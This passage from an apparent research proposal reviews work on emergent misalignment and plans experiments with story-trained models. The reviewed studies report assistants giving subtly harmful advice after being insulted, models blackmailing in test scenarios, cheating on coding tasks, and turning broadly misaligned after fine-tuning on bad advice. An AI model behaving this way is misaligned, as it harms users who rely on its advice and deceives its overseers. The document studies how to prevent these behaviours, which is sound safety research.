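| Ravfogel and colleagues | Yes | How common true statements were | None |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues, main test | No | How well a tag predicted truth | On new definitions |
| Krestnikov | Yes | Whether errors followed a rule | None |

The missing combination doesn't require stories. An experimenter could give each agent in the arithmetic data two operators, make errors on one predict errors on the other in the training data for only half of the models, and then fine-tune every model on errors with the first operator only. If errors on the second operator rose equally in both groups, the correlation in the training text would not explain why errors spread, at least in this setting. These models train quickly, so this would be a sensible pilot before generating millions of stories.

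However, arithmetic can't represent a lie, because wrong sums look the same whether an agent is dishonest or just bad at arithmetic. A story can distinguish the two by showing Sam break a cup and then blame the wind. It can also show another character being harmed, which a wrong sum can't.

Stories also require the model to track which character does what. Each line of the arithmetic data has one agent, named at the start, whereas in a story Sam may lie while Ben tears the coat. To test whether a model links the lie and the harm to the same person, the experimenter could have one character lie, then compare the probability the model assigns to that character doing harm with the probability it assigns to another character doing so.

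Existing models can pick up even a conditional trait from characters. In *Story Imprinting*, the helper characters in one set of stories turned harmful after someone insulted them, and an assistant fine-tuned on those stories did the same. A model that has read only nursery stories may be worse at separating characters.

Cost may also be less of an obstacle than it seems. Askin and colleagues considered controlled pretraining in natural language infeasible for a single study, but Minder and colleagues have since pretrained several versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, changing only what they added to the pretraining text. They did not vary which traits appeared together, but the same approach could be used to do so.

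## Larger models trained on chosen stories and documents

Groups at Geodesic Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Truthful AI have added chosen documents or stories to the training of much larger models. None balanced lying against villainy, but their results help show whether chosen text can protect a model from later harmful fine-tuning, and which characters a model copies when it learns from stories.

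### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model learned from ordinary text, and another learned from the same text with most documents that mention AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either well or badly. These documents included news articles, research papers and film summaries.

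The test consisted of 4,174 questions in which an AI must choose between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The researchers based the added documents on 2,671 of the questions and held back the rest, which came from a textbook.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices on questions behind the documents | Misaligned choices on held-back questions |
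|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The ordinary model scored near the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little preference either way, and the good examples seem to have given it one.

Much of the benefit lasted through later training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining also did better than the ordinary one, at 21%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier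 to target in later training. They trained only one model per condition, so this result could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a corpus with more villains produces a worse model.

In a side experiment, the researchers added stories during midtraining, including public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion. The stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents did. One possible reason is that most of a long story is plot and scenery. Another is that the documents closely resembled the test questions. The first problem should be smaller for the proposed corpora, where every story is short and includes the acts that matter.

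### All four models still became misaligned

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, one dataset at a time. Every model became misaligned on every dataset, as measured by the questions from the insecure-code work. Misalignment rates varied, but no pretraining text led to consistently lower rates than the others. After fine-tuning on financial advice, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

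This is strong evidence that pretraining does not easily protect a model. If good characters in the text were enough, the model that made misaligned choices 9% of the time should have had some advantage.

But the experiment didn't test the link between lying and villainy, because it changed how often AI systems behave well in the text and left the human liars and villains as they were. The added documents may even have strengthened the link, because deception was among the bad behaviours they covered and the AIs that behave well in them are usually honest.

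Bayes' rule shows why this difference matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary model initially assigns a 45% chance to its assistant being a bad character, and the improved model assigns 9%. Suppose a bad character is nine times as likely as a good one to give a certain kind of wrong answer.

| Wrong answers seen | Ordinary model | Improved model | Model for which wrong answers are no evidence |
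|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 9% | 45% |
| 1 | 88% | 47% | 45% |
| 2 | 99% | 89% | 45% |
| 3 | Over 99% | 99% | 45% |

The improved model's advantage disappears after about one more wrong answer, and fine-tuning includes thousands of them. The last column shows the aim of the decoupled corpus, in which villains are no rarer but lying is not evidence of villainy. Real training follows this arithmetic only loosely, but the two approaches clearly differ in how well they should withstand long fine-tuning.

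The fine-tuning data also differed from what the story experiment would use. Bad medical advice can injure the person who follows it, so it is direct evidence of harm as well as falsehood. A model pretrained on decoupled stories would probably also become harmful after fine-tuning on such advice, since in its stories a villain is someone who harms others. The decoupled corpus could be expected to protect only against falsehoods that hurt nobody.

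### Fine-tuning that leaves the motive open

Text used earlier in training can have a large effect on a model's choices when the fine-tuning examples fit more than one motive. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose ships for trade routes. During midtraining, some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

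Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using documents about the principles a model should follow. Two models with identical fine-tuning developed different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand.

Harmless falsehoods are similarly ambiguous. "Snow is hot" could come from a villain or from a hero playing a trick, so what the model has already read about liars could determine which character it learns. This is perhaps the best reason to expect the decoupled corpus to work even though good examples of AI did not.

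However, the effect mostly disappeared when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The charter model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, although it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation. A few fine-tuning examples of falsehoods that obviously hurt someone might likewise outweigh everything a story model had learned about kind liars and hide a real effect of the stories, so an experimenter should check every example for harm.

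*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, by a group that overlaps with Tice's, comes closer to changing what bad behaviour signifies. The researchers wrote documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, named by an invented token. They then fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on risky advice, with an instruction placing it in that mode, and tested it without the instruction. The documents more than halved misalignment outside the subject of the advice. The same instruction did not reduce it without the documents, so the token helped because the documents had given it a meaning.

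This supports the idea that a model can learn bad behaviour with less damage if earlier text has supplied a harmless explanation, but it also shows that this is hard to do reliably. The benefit did not carry over robustly to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to the fine-tuning instruction brought back some of the misalignment. Telling the model during fine-tuning to give harmful advice worked about as well against broad misalignment and needed no special documents. The decoupled corpus would have to work without any such label, because the fine-tuning falsehoods don't indicate which kind of liar is speaking.

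### What survived reasoning training

Reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason before answering could erase what they learned from chosen documents. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of this on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models.

The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model. They trained one on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on a similar amount about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. They left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents.

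On the multiple-choice questions by Tice and colleagues, the three models still ranked in the expected order after reasoning training. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. The ranking no longer held on tests less like the documents. In conversation, the model trained on examples of good AI and the one trained on examples of bad AI scored similarly on most tests, including whether they deceived users. The first did better on a blackmail scenario, and the second did better on a set of difficult moral trade-offs. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

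Both sets of documents either improved the scores on every conversation test or did not worsen them. The researchers suggest that training on documents about AI safety may have made the topic more prominent to the models, however the AI systems in the documents behaved. Similarly, in the story experiment, if a model trained on stories about lying differs from one trained on ordinary stories, the cause could be how much lying the stories contain rather than who lies. Comparing the coupled, decoupled and reversed corpora avoids this problem because all three contain the same number of lies and villains.

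Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got a more encouraging result in *Teaching Claude Why*. They took pretrained Claude models and trained them further on fictional stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, a document describing the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misaligned behaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail or the other situations in the tests. A larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and improvements from this kind of training persisted through reinforcement learning.

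The two results don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI's model also did better on blackmail after training on documents about good AI, and the companies used different documents, models and later training. Anthropic's documents explained the principles behind good behaviour. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations in which an assistant avoided a harmful action, and misalignment fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A story that explains why its hero lies may therefore have a stronger effect than one that only shows the lie.

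Neither company later fine-tuned its models on harmless falsehoods. OpenAI's tests included the standard questions for emergent misalignment, but OpenAI did not first train the model in the way that causes it. The results therefore show how long an effect of chosen text can last, but not whether such text prevents spillover.

### A hundred stories about sabotage

Most of this work used documents about AI. *Story Imprinting*, which tested whether an assistant picks up traits from stories, used only human characters, so it is more relevant to the proposed corpora.

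In each story, one person advises another in an everyday situation such as planning a trip. In the sabotage stories, the adviser gives good advice until the other person insults them, then stays friendly but gives subtly harmful advice. In the harmless stories, nobody is rude and the advice stays good. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 contained sabotage. In each training example, a user asked for a story and the assistant wrote it.

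They then tested the assistant in ordinary conversations. A second model played a user asking about subjects such as medicine, home safety and cooking, none of which matched the situations in the stories. In some conversations, the user insulted the assistant partway through.

After training on 100 sabotage stories, 1.7% of the total, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations that included an insult and in none where the user stayed polite. With no sabotage stories, the rate after an insult was 0.9%. In one example, the assistant gave safe advice about a circuit breaker that kept tripping but, after a rude message, recommended a way to bypass the breaker.

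The 16% figure may include some flattery as well as sabotage. The model playing the user wrote its own messages, so an angry user might complain about the safe advice, and the assistant might change it to please them. To check, the researchers wrote four conversations with fixed messages, in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one, a parent mentions an eight-month-old baby and later asks whether to put banana or honey in the baby's oatmeal. Honey can make babies dangerously ill.

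In this stricter test, the models trained on 100 sabotage stories made almost no unsafe recommendations. Those trained on 2,000 made them in 8% to 64% of cases, depending on the conversation. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, was more easily affected. After 100 stories it recommended the unsafe option in 3% to 22% of cases, although in one conversation it did so in 13% of cases without any sabotage stories. The basic finding therefore holds, but 100 stories may not be enough to produce clear sabotage in every model.

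Human-written villain documents, by contrast, did not reliably cause misalignment in the experiments by Vetter and colleagues. The sabotage stories were synthetic and repeated a single pattern of behaviour in people who otherwise acted much like an assistant.

### Learning from a character's body language

A story can show what a character is like without the character saying it. To test whether models learn from this, the researchers generated conversations in which one person helps another with a spreadsheet or with emotional support, then had a model add the narration. In one version, the helper's gestures suggest that they enjoy spreadsheets and dislike giving emotional support, and in another they suggest the opposite. The helper gives good advice either way and never states a preference.

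Because the narration came from a separate step, the researchers could change it without rewriting the dialogue. They also used two judge models to remove stories in which the narrator stated the preference outright.

Before fine-tuning, Kimi-K2.6 chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 36% of the time. This rose to 66% after fine-tuning on stories in which helpers seemed to like spreadsheets, and fell to 16% after stories in which they seemed to dislike them. After stories with neutral narration, it was 43%. The preference also spread to related tasks that did not appear in the stories, such as logic puzzles.

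This complicates the earlier evidence that models ignore a narrator's warning that a claim is false, since models can evidently learn from narration that shows how a character feels. In the story corpora, lying heroes might blush while lying villains smile. A model could then learn that only lies told with pleasure predict harm, and it would still link those lies to villainy. The experimenter should therefore balance the liars' apparent feelings as well as their motives.

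### Which characters the assistant copies

The researchers next asked whether an assistant copies everyone in a story equally. They gave two types of character different odd habits. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters started talking about crows. An assistant wouldn't normally do either, so mentioning bees or crows after fine-tuning shows which type of character it copied.

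After training on 4,000 stories about each type of character, Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The researchers call this the affinity effect, meaning that an assistant learns more from characters who resemble it. The gap was smaller when the other character was equally polite but asked for help instead of giving it. In that case, the model showed the helper's habit in about 30% of conversations and the help-seeker's in about 20%.

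Because bees might be easier to work into a conversation than crows, the researchers repeated each comparison with the habits swapped, so that the helpful characters talked about crows. They also repeated the comparisons with another pair of habits, talking like a pirate and talking like Shakespeare. The helpful characters still had more influence.

A language model may write helpful and dismissive characters differently in ways nobody intended. To avoid this in one comparison, the researchers left a placeholder in each story for the name of the helper's university. They filled it in only after the story was finished, with either a famous university such as Yale or a less prestigious one. Apart from these names, the two types of story came from the same pool. GPT-4.1 picked up habits from the characters linked to famous universities 49.6% of the time, and from the others 21.7% of the time.

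The same method suits the broken-cup stories, which have two gaps, but it doesn't work for traits that affect everything a character says. The researchers acknowledge that they could not turn a helpful character into a sarcastic one by replacing a few words.

Instructing the assistant to be dismissive or sarcastic also tended to switch it to the habit of the matching character. The models had therefore learned both habits and linked each to a kind of person. Similarly, a coupled model in the story experiment has to learn that lying and cruelty belong to the same kind of person.

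*Story Imprinting* argues that its results complicate the persona selection model. A story in which a man talks about crows isn't direct evidence about who the assistant is, so a model that used its training only to work out who the assistant is would have no obvious reason to copy him. The researchers suggest that the model matches patterns in its internal state, so a habit carries over when the assistant's situation resembles the character's. On this view, a decoupled corpus might reduce spillover simply by teaching the model many different things that can follow a lie, without the model inferring whether a liar is a villain.

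### The same effect without an assistant

GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 had both been trained extensively to be helpful assistants, and that training might have caused the affinity effect. The researchers therefore repeated the comparisons with DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, a pretrained model without such training. They fine-tuned it on the stories as plain text, without user prompts.

This model had no built-in assistant, so the researchers created one at test time by starting the prompt with sample conversations. One set showed a helpful and honest AI, and another showed Fred, an irritable man who would rather watch television than answer questions. The helpful AI picked up more habits from the helpful character in all five comparisons. Fred picked up more from the dismissive and sarcastic characters when they were available.

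This is encouraging for the story experiment, because a small story model will not have an assistant either. It suggests that a model can learn a habit from one character and apply it to a similar new character that appears only in a prompt. However, the DeepSeek model had already learned a great deal about helpful and irritable people from a vast amount of ordinary text before it was trained on these stories. The transfer was also much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary pretraining data. That dilution would affect a general-purpose model but not one trained only on stories.

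### Lying heroes could teach an assistant to lie

The affinity effect creates a problem for using decoupled stories as a safety measure. The stories are meant to stop lying from leading to harm, and they do this partly by showing kind, helpful people who lie. Those are the characters an assistant is most likely to copy. An assistant trained on them might become less likely to turn cruel after learning falsehoods, but more likely to lie.

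The invented corpora of 300 villains and 700 heroes show the trade-off.

| Corpus | Heroes who lie | Chance that a liar is a villain |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 10% | 79% |
| Decoupled | 34% | 30% |
| Reversed | 44% | 9% |
| Decoupled by making villains honest | 10% | 30% |

If the total number of liars is fixed, weakening the link between lying and villainy means having fewer villains and more heroes lie. In the last row, 240 of the coupled corpus's lying villains instead become honest while heroes lie no more often than before.

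This fourth corpus changes the total number of liars, so it is a poor replacement for the main decoupled corpus in the experiment, but a developer who wants a safer model doesn't need to keep that total fixed. Training a few extra models on this corpus would be worthwhile, because if honest villains reduced spillover as much as lying heroes did, they would be the better choice.

Nobody has shown that training on stories with lying heroes would make an assistant dishonest. The closest evidence is the sabotage experiment, but its deceptive helpers also cause harm, so the results don't show whether an assistant would copy a harmless lie. Lying might also stay limited to the situations in the stories, as the sabotage did when users remained polite. It would then do little damage if the stories included only lies about things like surprise parties.

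But kind lies could easily spread further than that. Heroes in children's stories often lie to spare someone's feelings, and assistants often have to tell people things they don't want to hear. A user who asks whether their business plan is sound needs an honest answer, even if a kind character in a story would praise the plan. Giving the hero a good reason for lying could make this worse if models learn as effectively from reasons as they did in Anthropic's experiments.

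One response is to give the lies to heroes who don't resemble an assistant, such as a child who has broken a cup. The assistant might then copy them less, but it might also learn less about what lying means and keep treating a lie in its own voice as a sign of villainy. The small gap between helpers and people asking for help suggests that changing a character's role may offer only weak protection.

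An experimenter could test the risk by fine-tuning two copies of an existing model, one on stories in which helpful people tell kind lies and the other on the same stories with the lies replaced by the truth. Both copies would then answer questions where honesty is unwelcome, such as a request for feedback on a bad poem. Next, the experimenter would fine-tune both on harmless falsehoods and measure whether they became harmful on other subjects. The trade-off would be real if the first copy lied more at the start but ended up less harmful than the second.

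## Model size and cost

Most of the models that became misaligned in these experiments have billions of parameters, while the largest SimpleStories model has 35 million. An experimenter can afford to pretrain dozens of models that small, but the effort would be wasted if they were too small to show any spillover.

### The smallest models known to show the effect

In 2025, the researchers who created the standard datasets of bad advice fine-tuned nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Every model, even the smallest, showed emergent misalignment on every dataset. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time, and 95% of its answers were coherent. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment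 & Realignment* (Tennant, Timm and colleagues, 2025) also reports severe misalignment in smaller open models trained on dangerous medical advice.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* seems to contradict this. It compares 12 open models (4 to 671 billion parameters) fine-tuned on insecure code with copies fine-tuned on secure code. The models completed 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and a judge model scored the endings. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both seeds tested. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, the correlation between model size and this effect was 0.67.

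Even within this study, the effect didn't closely follow model size. Llama-3.1-70B showed a clear effect with one seed and narrowly missed significance with the other (p = 0.051). The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 without assistant training was also inconsistent, although it is as large as the version with the strongest effect.

The training data probably explain most of the disagreement. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, and all 12 models became misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters. The paper's test sentences concern harm and safety, which are much closer to reckless advice than to code. Li and colleagues' results support this explanation, since changing only the format of the training data roughly halved misalignment. Apparently, small models can show the effect when the training data resemble the test, but only very large ones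 show it reliably when the data are as different from the test as code is. Misalignment still correlated with model size (0.90) when the training data were medical advice.

This is partly encouraging for the story experiment, because its fine-tuning scenes and test openings are both simple stories. But the experiment's falsehoods are harmless, unlike reckless medical advice, and the smallest model in which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested harmless falsehoods has 7 billion parameters, 200 times as many as the largest SimpleStories model.

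### What a null result would mean for a story model

A model with 0.5 billion parameters is 14 times as large as the largest SimpleStories model and 400 times as large as the smallest, which has 1.25 million. These ratios probably exaggerate the difference, since a general model uses much of its capacity for facts and languages that a story model never sees. The coupled corpus also links lying to villainy much more strongly than ordinary fiction probably does. Experiments by Joshi and colleagues and by Askin and colleagues, which trained small models from scratch, also suggest that generalising from one behaviour to another doesn't require billions of parameters, although neither experiment involved characters.

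The smallest story models are a poor choice. To learn how lying relates to villainy, a model has to remember who lied until that character helps or harms someone, and the smallest models lose track of much simpler things. In the probing tests by Finke and colleagues, the model with 1.25 million parameters often reached only about half the accuracy of the best model, so it makes sense to start at 35 million parameters.

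A suitable tokenizer may help as much as a larger model. Finke and colleagues built one with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens for their stories. With it, their largest model scored 26.7 points higher for coherence on a 100-point scale than the same architecture with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and had 35 million parameters instead of 65 million.

If the coupled models learn the link and respond to the honest-harm training but show no spillover from lies, then a strong link in the text is not enough to cause spillover in a model of this size. The link could still be the reason larger models become harmful. The experimenter could look for a trend by training coupled models with 5, 11 and 35 million parameters. If the preference for harmful endings after fine-tuning on lies rose with size, even slightly, a larger model would be worth paying for.

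A clear result at 35 million parameters might not hold for larger models. If the coupled and decoupled models showed equal spillover, a larger model might still form a concept of a liar that the small ones lacked. If only the coupled models showed spillover, a larger model might distinguish between kinds of liar and rely less on a broad link between lying and villainy.

### How long to fine-tune

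Stopping fine-tuning too early could also produce a false null result. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the models that became misaligned had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task before any misalignment appeared. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level by step 8 of 40, and its misalignment rose sharply afterwards. An experimenter who stopped training the story models as soon as they stated the falsehoods might therefore miss the spillover.

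The effect may begin earlier than these figures show, because the researchers looked for the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with no statistically significant misalignment and could have missed a small effect. With medical advice, misalignment appeared much sooner, after 39% of the improvement in training loss on average.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, question whether stopping training early separates the two at all. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, varying settings such as training length. They then measured how often each model showed the behaviour on the training subject and on other subjects, and converted these rates with the probit function before comparing them. The function expresses a percentage as a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84%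 becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

For each pair of subjects, the results from all five models fell close to a single line. Shorter training mostly moved a model down the line, so the behaviour spread less because the model had learned less of it. The line is only a rough guide for new models. When the researchers left out one model and predicted its unsafe answers from the others, the median R² was 0.67, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

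The two findings may be compatible, because a model that scores close to 100% on a task may still have much to learn. On the probit scale, going from 98% to 99.9% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 84%.

The experimenter can test whether the decoupled models are less harmful only because they learned the falsehoods less well by saving checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and plotting harm in new stories against the share of falsehoods the model produces. If that is the only reason, the decoupled models will fall on the same line as the coupled ones but lower down. If they are less harmful even when they produce just as many falsehoods, something else must explain the difference, such as the link in the stories. Every run should update the same layers, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that training only the last three layers made unsafe behaviour spread less for a given amount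 of learning.

### The budget for 35 million parameters

A corpus the size of SimpleStories has 2 million stories of about 225 words each, or about 450 million words. Finke and colleagues report that each of their models takes at most 12 hours to train on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Training with ten seeds on each of three corpora would therefore take at most 360 GPU-hours.

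The three corpora can share stories, so they require fewer than 6 million different ones. For every 1,000 stories in each corpus, the shared pool must hold as many of each type as any one corpus uses: 270 with lying villains, 270 with honest villains, 310 with lying heroes and 630 with honest heroes. That makes 1,480, so a pool of 2.96 million stories is enough for all three. If the judge model rejects one story in five, the generating model has to write 3.7 million.

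Prices vary between suppliers and change quickly, so the table assumes round figures of $2 per GPU-hour, $1 per million tokens that a language model writes and $0.20 per million tokens that it reads. It also assumes 300 tokens per story, 200 tokens of instructions for each story written or judged, and ten minutes to fine-tune and test each model. Each of the 30 pretrained models has six fine-tuned copies, one for each proposed fine-tuning set.

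| Item | Amount | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining 30 models | 360 GPU-hours | $720 |
| Fine-tuning and testing 180 copies | 30 GPU-hours | $60 |
| Writing 3.7 million stories | 1.1 billion tokens written, 0.7 billion read | $1,260 |
| Judging those stories | 1.9 billion tokens read | $370 |
| Judging 300 new stories from each of 210 models | 32 million tokens read | $6 |
| Total | | About $2,400 |

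The assumed cost of writing the stories is not too low. Nadăș and colleagues paid about $405 for 3 million fables from a small open model. At that rate, 3.7 million would cost about $500. A better model might cost more per token but write lying heroes more convincingly.

Writing and judging the corpora would cost about twice as much as the GPU time. If new stories were drawn for every seed, as proposed, writing ten separate pools would raise that cost from about $1,600 to $16,000. A cheaper compromise is to write one pool somewhat larger than necessary and draw a different random sample from it for each seed, although the samples would overlap heavily.

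The largest cost may be people's time. Labelling 300 stories from each of the four cells at one minute per story takes 20 hours, or 40 if two people label each story.

### Comparison with a 6.9-billion-parameter model

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed for training from the size of the model and the amount of text:

> operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. At about 1.3 tokens per word, 450 million words come to roughly 600 million tokens. One pass through them with a 35-million-parameter model takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations.

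Tice and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens, including midtraining. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model this way takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, or 180,000 times as many. They report that each run took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors, which are newer and faster than the A100. Thirty such runs would take 600,000 hours, or $1.2 million even at $2 an hour.

At the same speed per processor, one pass of the small model through its stories would take about seven minutes. Small models use a processor less efficiently and may need several passes, so 12 hours is the safer figure to budget. But the estimate suggests that the actual compute could be well below 360 GPU-hours.

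### Models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters

If 35 million parameters proved too few, the next step would be a larger story model. The table assumes that each model makes one pass through its text, with about 17 tokens per parameter. The times for the story models are extrapolated from the 6.9-billion-parameter runs.

| Parameters | Tokens | Stories needed | Operations per run | H100-hours per run |
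|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 0.6 billion | 2 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 1.7 billion | 5.7 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.9 |
| 1 billion | 17 billion | 57 million | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 90 |
| 6.9 billion | 550 billion | Mostly web text | 2.3 × 10²² | 20,000 (reported) |

Moving up to a model with 100 million parameters would be easy. At the prices assumed above, training a model with 1 billion parameters would still be affordable, at about $180 of processor time per run, but writing and judging 57 million stories for a single corpus would cost about $31,000. The generating model would probably also start to repeat itself. Training on 2 million stories many times would be cheaper, but a model with more parameters than training tokens could memorise much of the corpus instead of learning general patterns from it.

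### Mixing stories with general text

General text could supply the missing tokens and would give the model more kinds of behaviour to test. But it would also bring back any link between lying and villainy that ordinary text contains.

Suppose that half of the characters a model reads about come from decoupled stories, with a phi of zero, and half from general text with a phi of 0.22, the value suggested earlier as closer to ordinary fiction. If villains and liars are equally common in both, the mixture has a phi of 0.11. Stories with a phi of −0.22 would bring the average to zero, but a model can easily tell a nursery story from a web page and might learn a separate link between lying and villainy for each. Nobody has measured phi for web text, so the experimenter wouldn't know how far below zero to set the stories' phi.

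Another option is to filter the general text. Tice and colleagues removed most mentions of AI with a list of blocked terms, which flagged about 9% of their pretraining documents. Lying is much harder to find this way, because a lie need not contain any particular word. Adding only text with few people or characters in it, such as descriptions of plants or machines, would be safer but would teach the model little about people.

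### Continuing to pretrain an open model

The cheapest way to work with a large model is to continue pretraining an existing one on the stories. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 22 H100-hours for one pass through 600 million tokens. It would already be capable enough for the usual tests, and the experimenter could choose one known to become misaligned after fine-tuning on harmless falsehoods.

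Text added late in training can have a large effect. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI by adding them only during midtraining, the last tenth of the training text. However, their documents were about how an AI assistant behaves, while the stories would have to weaken a link between lying and villainy that the model may have learned from a vast number of human characters.

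Fine-tuning on falsehoods might also bring back the ordinary association between liars and villains, even if the stories had weakened it. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Ji and colleagues as showing that models tend to revert toward what they learned in pretraining, and that this tendency grows with model size and the amount of data.

Continued pretraining is a good way to extend a positive result to a more realistic setting than a nursery-story model, but a poor way to rule out the explanation. If models given decoupled stories showed less spillover than models given coupled ones, that would be good evidence that the stories matter. If there were no difference, the existing link between lying and villainy might have been too strong to change.

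Superficial differences between datasets can also produce misleading results. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The good advice seemed to protect the model against the second round of bad advice when the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, but the model became misaligned again once the researchers matched their lengths. Matching the lengths of the stories therefore matters for large models too.

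### A sequence of runs

The experimenter should train the coupled models before committing the rest of the budget, because only those models can show whether there is a spillover to explain. The hours below are based on the 12-hour limit for models with 35 million parameters and the estimates above for larger ones.

| Stage | Runs | GPU-hours | Go on if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the stories | None: write and label 4,000 stories | 0 | All four cells match their plans | Revise the instructions |
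| 2. Test the pretraining | Three coupled models, 35 million parameters | 36 | A lie raises the chance of harm to about 79%, and the models recall the planted facts | Train for longer or use a larger model |
| 3. Look for spillover | Fine-tune those three on lies, true answers and honest harm | About 2 | Lies raise harm in new stories (go to stage 5) | Adjust the fine-tuning, then go to stage 4 |
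| 4. Increase the size | Three coupled models at 100 million parameters, then three at 1 billion | 3, then 270 | Lies raise harm in new stories | Stop |
| 5. Run the main comparison | Ten new models per corpus, at the smallest size that showed spillover | 360 at 35 million | The coupled and decoupled models clearly differ | Repeat once at a larger size, then stop |
| 6. Extend the result | Continue pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model, ten runs on each of two corpora | About 440 | | |

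The first three stages use less than 40 GPU-hours, but stage 2 requires the whole coupled corpus, which accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of writing and judging stories. A pilot that makes several passes over a few hundred thousand stories would be cheaper and could show whether a model learns the link at all. If the model didn't learn it, though, the cause might be the small number of stories.

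If stage 3 shows no spillover from lies, using a larger model is reasonable only if honest harm did spread to new stories. If honest harm didn't spread either, the experimenter should fix the fine-tuning or the test before paying for a larger model.

Stopping at 1 billion parameters is a judgment about cost. Training on bad advice has caused misalignment in general-purpose models of that size, so if models pretrained on stories that couple lying with villainy showed no spillover from lies at the same size, that would suggest harmless falsehoods are too weak a trigger in this setting. The cost of writing enough stories for the next size up would also be hard to justify.

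Stage 5 uses newly pretrained models, because the earlier ones will have been used to choose the size and settings. If the main comparison needs 100 million parameters, 30 runs would take only about 27 H100-hours per pass, but the shared pool would grow to about 8.4 million stories. At 1 billion parameters, the runs would take about 2,700 H100-hours and the pool would cost more than $45,000. At that price, it might be better to leave out the reversed corpus and train only coupled and decoupled models.
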